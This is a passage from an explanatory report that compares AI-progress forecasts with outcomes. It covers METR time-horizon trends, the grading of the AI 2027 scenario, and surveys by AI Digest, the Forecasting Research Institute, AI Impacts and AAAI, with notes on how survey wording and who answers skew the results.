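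The doubling time is probably better evidence, because changing the tasks tends to affect it less. The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% but shortened the doubling time since 2023 by only about a fifth. So the slowdown hadn't appeared by November, though the forecast also covers 2027. The plateau implied by Ge and colleagues' logistic curve has fared worse, because its ceiling was no more than about 7 hours.

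### How *AI 2027* has done

The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the story, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same step would take 32 months and fall in late 2027. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

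The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's 80% horizon was 66% as fast as the curve the forecasters had published, which contained an error, but 104% as fast as the curve their model should have produced. Naam's comparison with company records of real work is a much harsher test.

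By November the group thought AI was speeding up AI research sooner than in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods still give different dates for a more modest milestone, AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Extrapolating from employees' reported speed-ups gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate of the current acceleration gives a median of February 2027, although adding a condition for slower progress in May makes that date later.

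These forecasts change a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was close to the scenario's dates when he began writing it, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). It had slipped to late 2029 by the start of 2026, and the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues brought it forward by more than a year. Shifts this large within a year suggest that any single date needs a wide margin of error, though it is sensible to revise a forecast when evidence arrives. Other people also moved towards earlier dates in November. Dwarkesh Patel, who had questioned whether models were as capable as their makers believed, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

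A company forecast also has a few months left to come true. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt explains why he was sceptical in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Models have since produced major results in mathematics, but the forecast covers most disciplines, and METR's staff still found models weak at designing evaluations.

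### Surveys of forecasters

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* survey (2025) had 421 respondents, who answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period, so some of them knew about a large advance that the others didn't. Epoch AI compared the median answers with what had happened by the end of 2025.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
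| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

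The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, while some of the others were too high and some too low. Revenue is the better test of whether forecasters anticipate exponential growth, since it has no maximum score. Many respondents seem to have correctly assumed exponential growth but underestimated its rate, expecting revenue to multiply by two to three each year. The starting figure they saw was out of date, but even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

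These respondents were not a representative sample of experts. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter. Most of those who had worked in or studied AI had five years' experience or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents who expected this later did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it sooner, so accuracy in predicting benchmarks a year ahead is little help in judging whose long-term forecast is right.

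The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel called LEAP, with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, with 1.5 hours as the starting point. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

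Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's old long-run rate. The experts forecast much slower growth in later years. Their median date for an 8-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in mid-2030, it takes almost three years to double. Even at the old seven-month pace, Mythos Preview's result would grow to 8 hours by about February 2027. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037, so all three groups' forecasts implied a sharp slowdown.

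The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote the 2050 figure without the condition. With the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century included, the overall chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057. The spread is more informative than either date because it shows that well-informed people disagree by decades.

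LEAP also surveys the same people more than once, which separates changes of mind from changes in who answers. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first round, in mid-2025, and this one, most moved only slightly towards expecting a larger impact from AI by 2040. The share of these experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

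In a pilot survey reported by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The median expert put it at 20.5% and the median superforecaster at 18%. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had already doubled in speed, although public models' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete) were still far below a month. The survey and the later estimate measured different things, but the acceleration seems to have begun at shorter horizons than the survey question assumed.

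### Who answers, and what they are asked

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year or so later, AI Digest asked its respondents about the same milestone, and their median answer was 2030. Progress between the surveys may explain some of the 17-year difference, but much of it probably comes from who answered.

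The wording of a question can matter even more. AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the forecast chance reached 50% in 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so this date should be close to the 2047 date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Quoting only one of these dates can make the same researchers seem to expect full automation much sooner or much later.

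The Forecasting Research Institute's survey had a different problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for what happened. The institute then reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 25% for a scenario they consider impossible. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out.

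A survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, asked whether scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. A respondent could give that answer and still expect AGI soon through a new method, so the result is not a forecast of slow progress, though it is often taken as one. It is also unclear what "current approaches" covered, because reinforcement learning for reasoning had only just become a major part of training.
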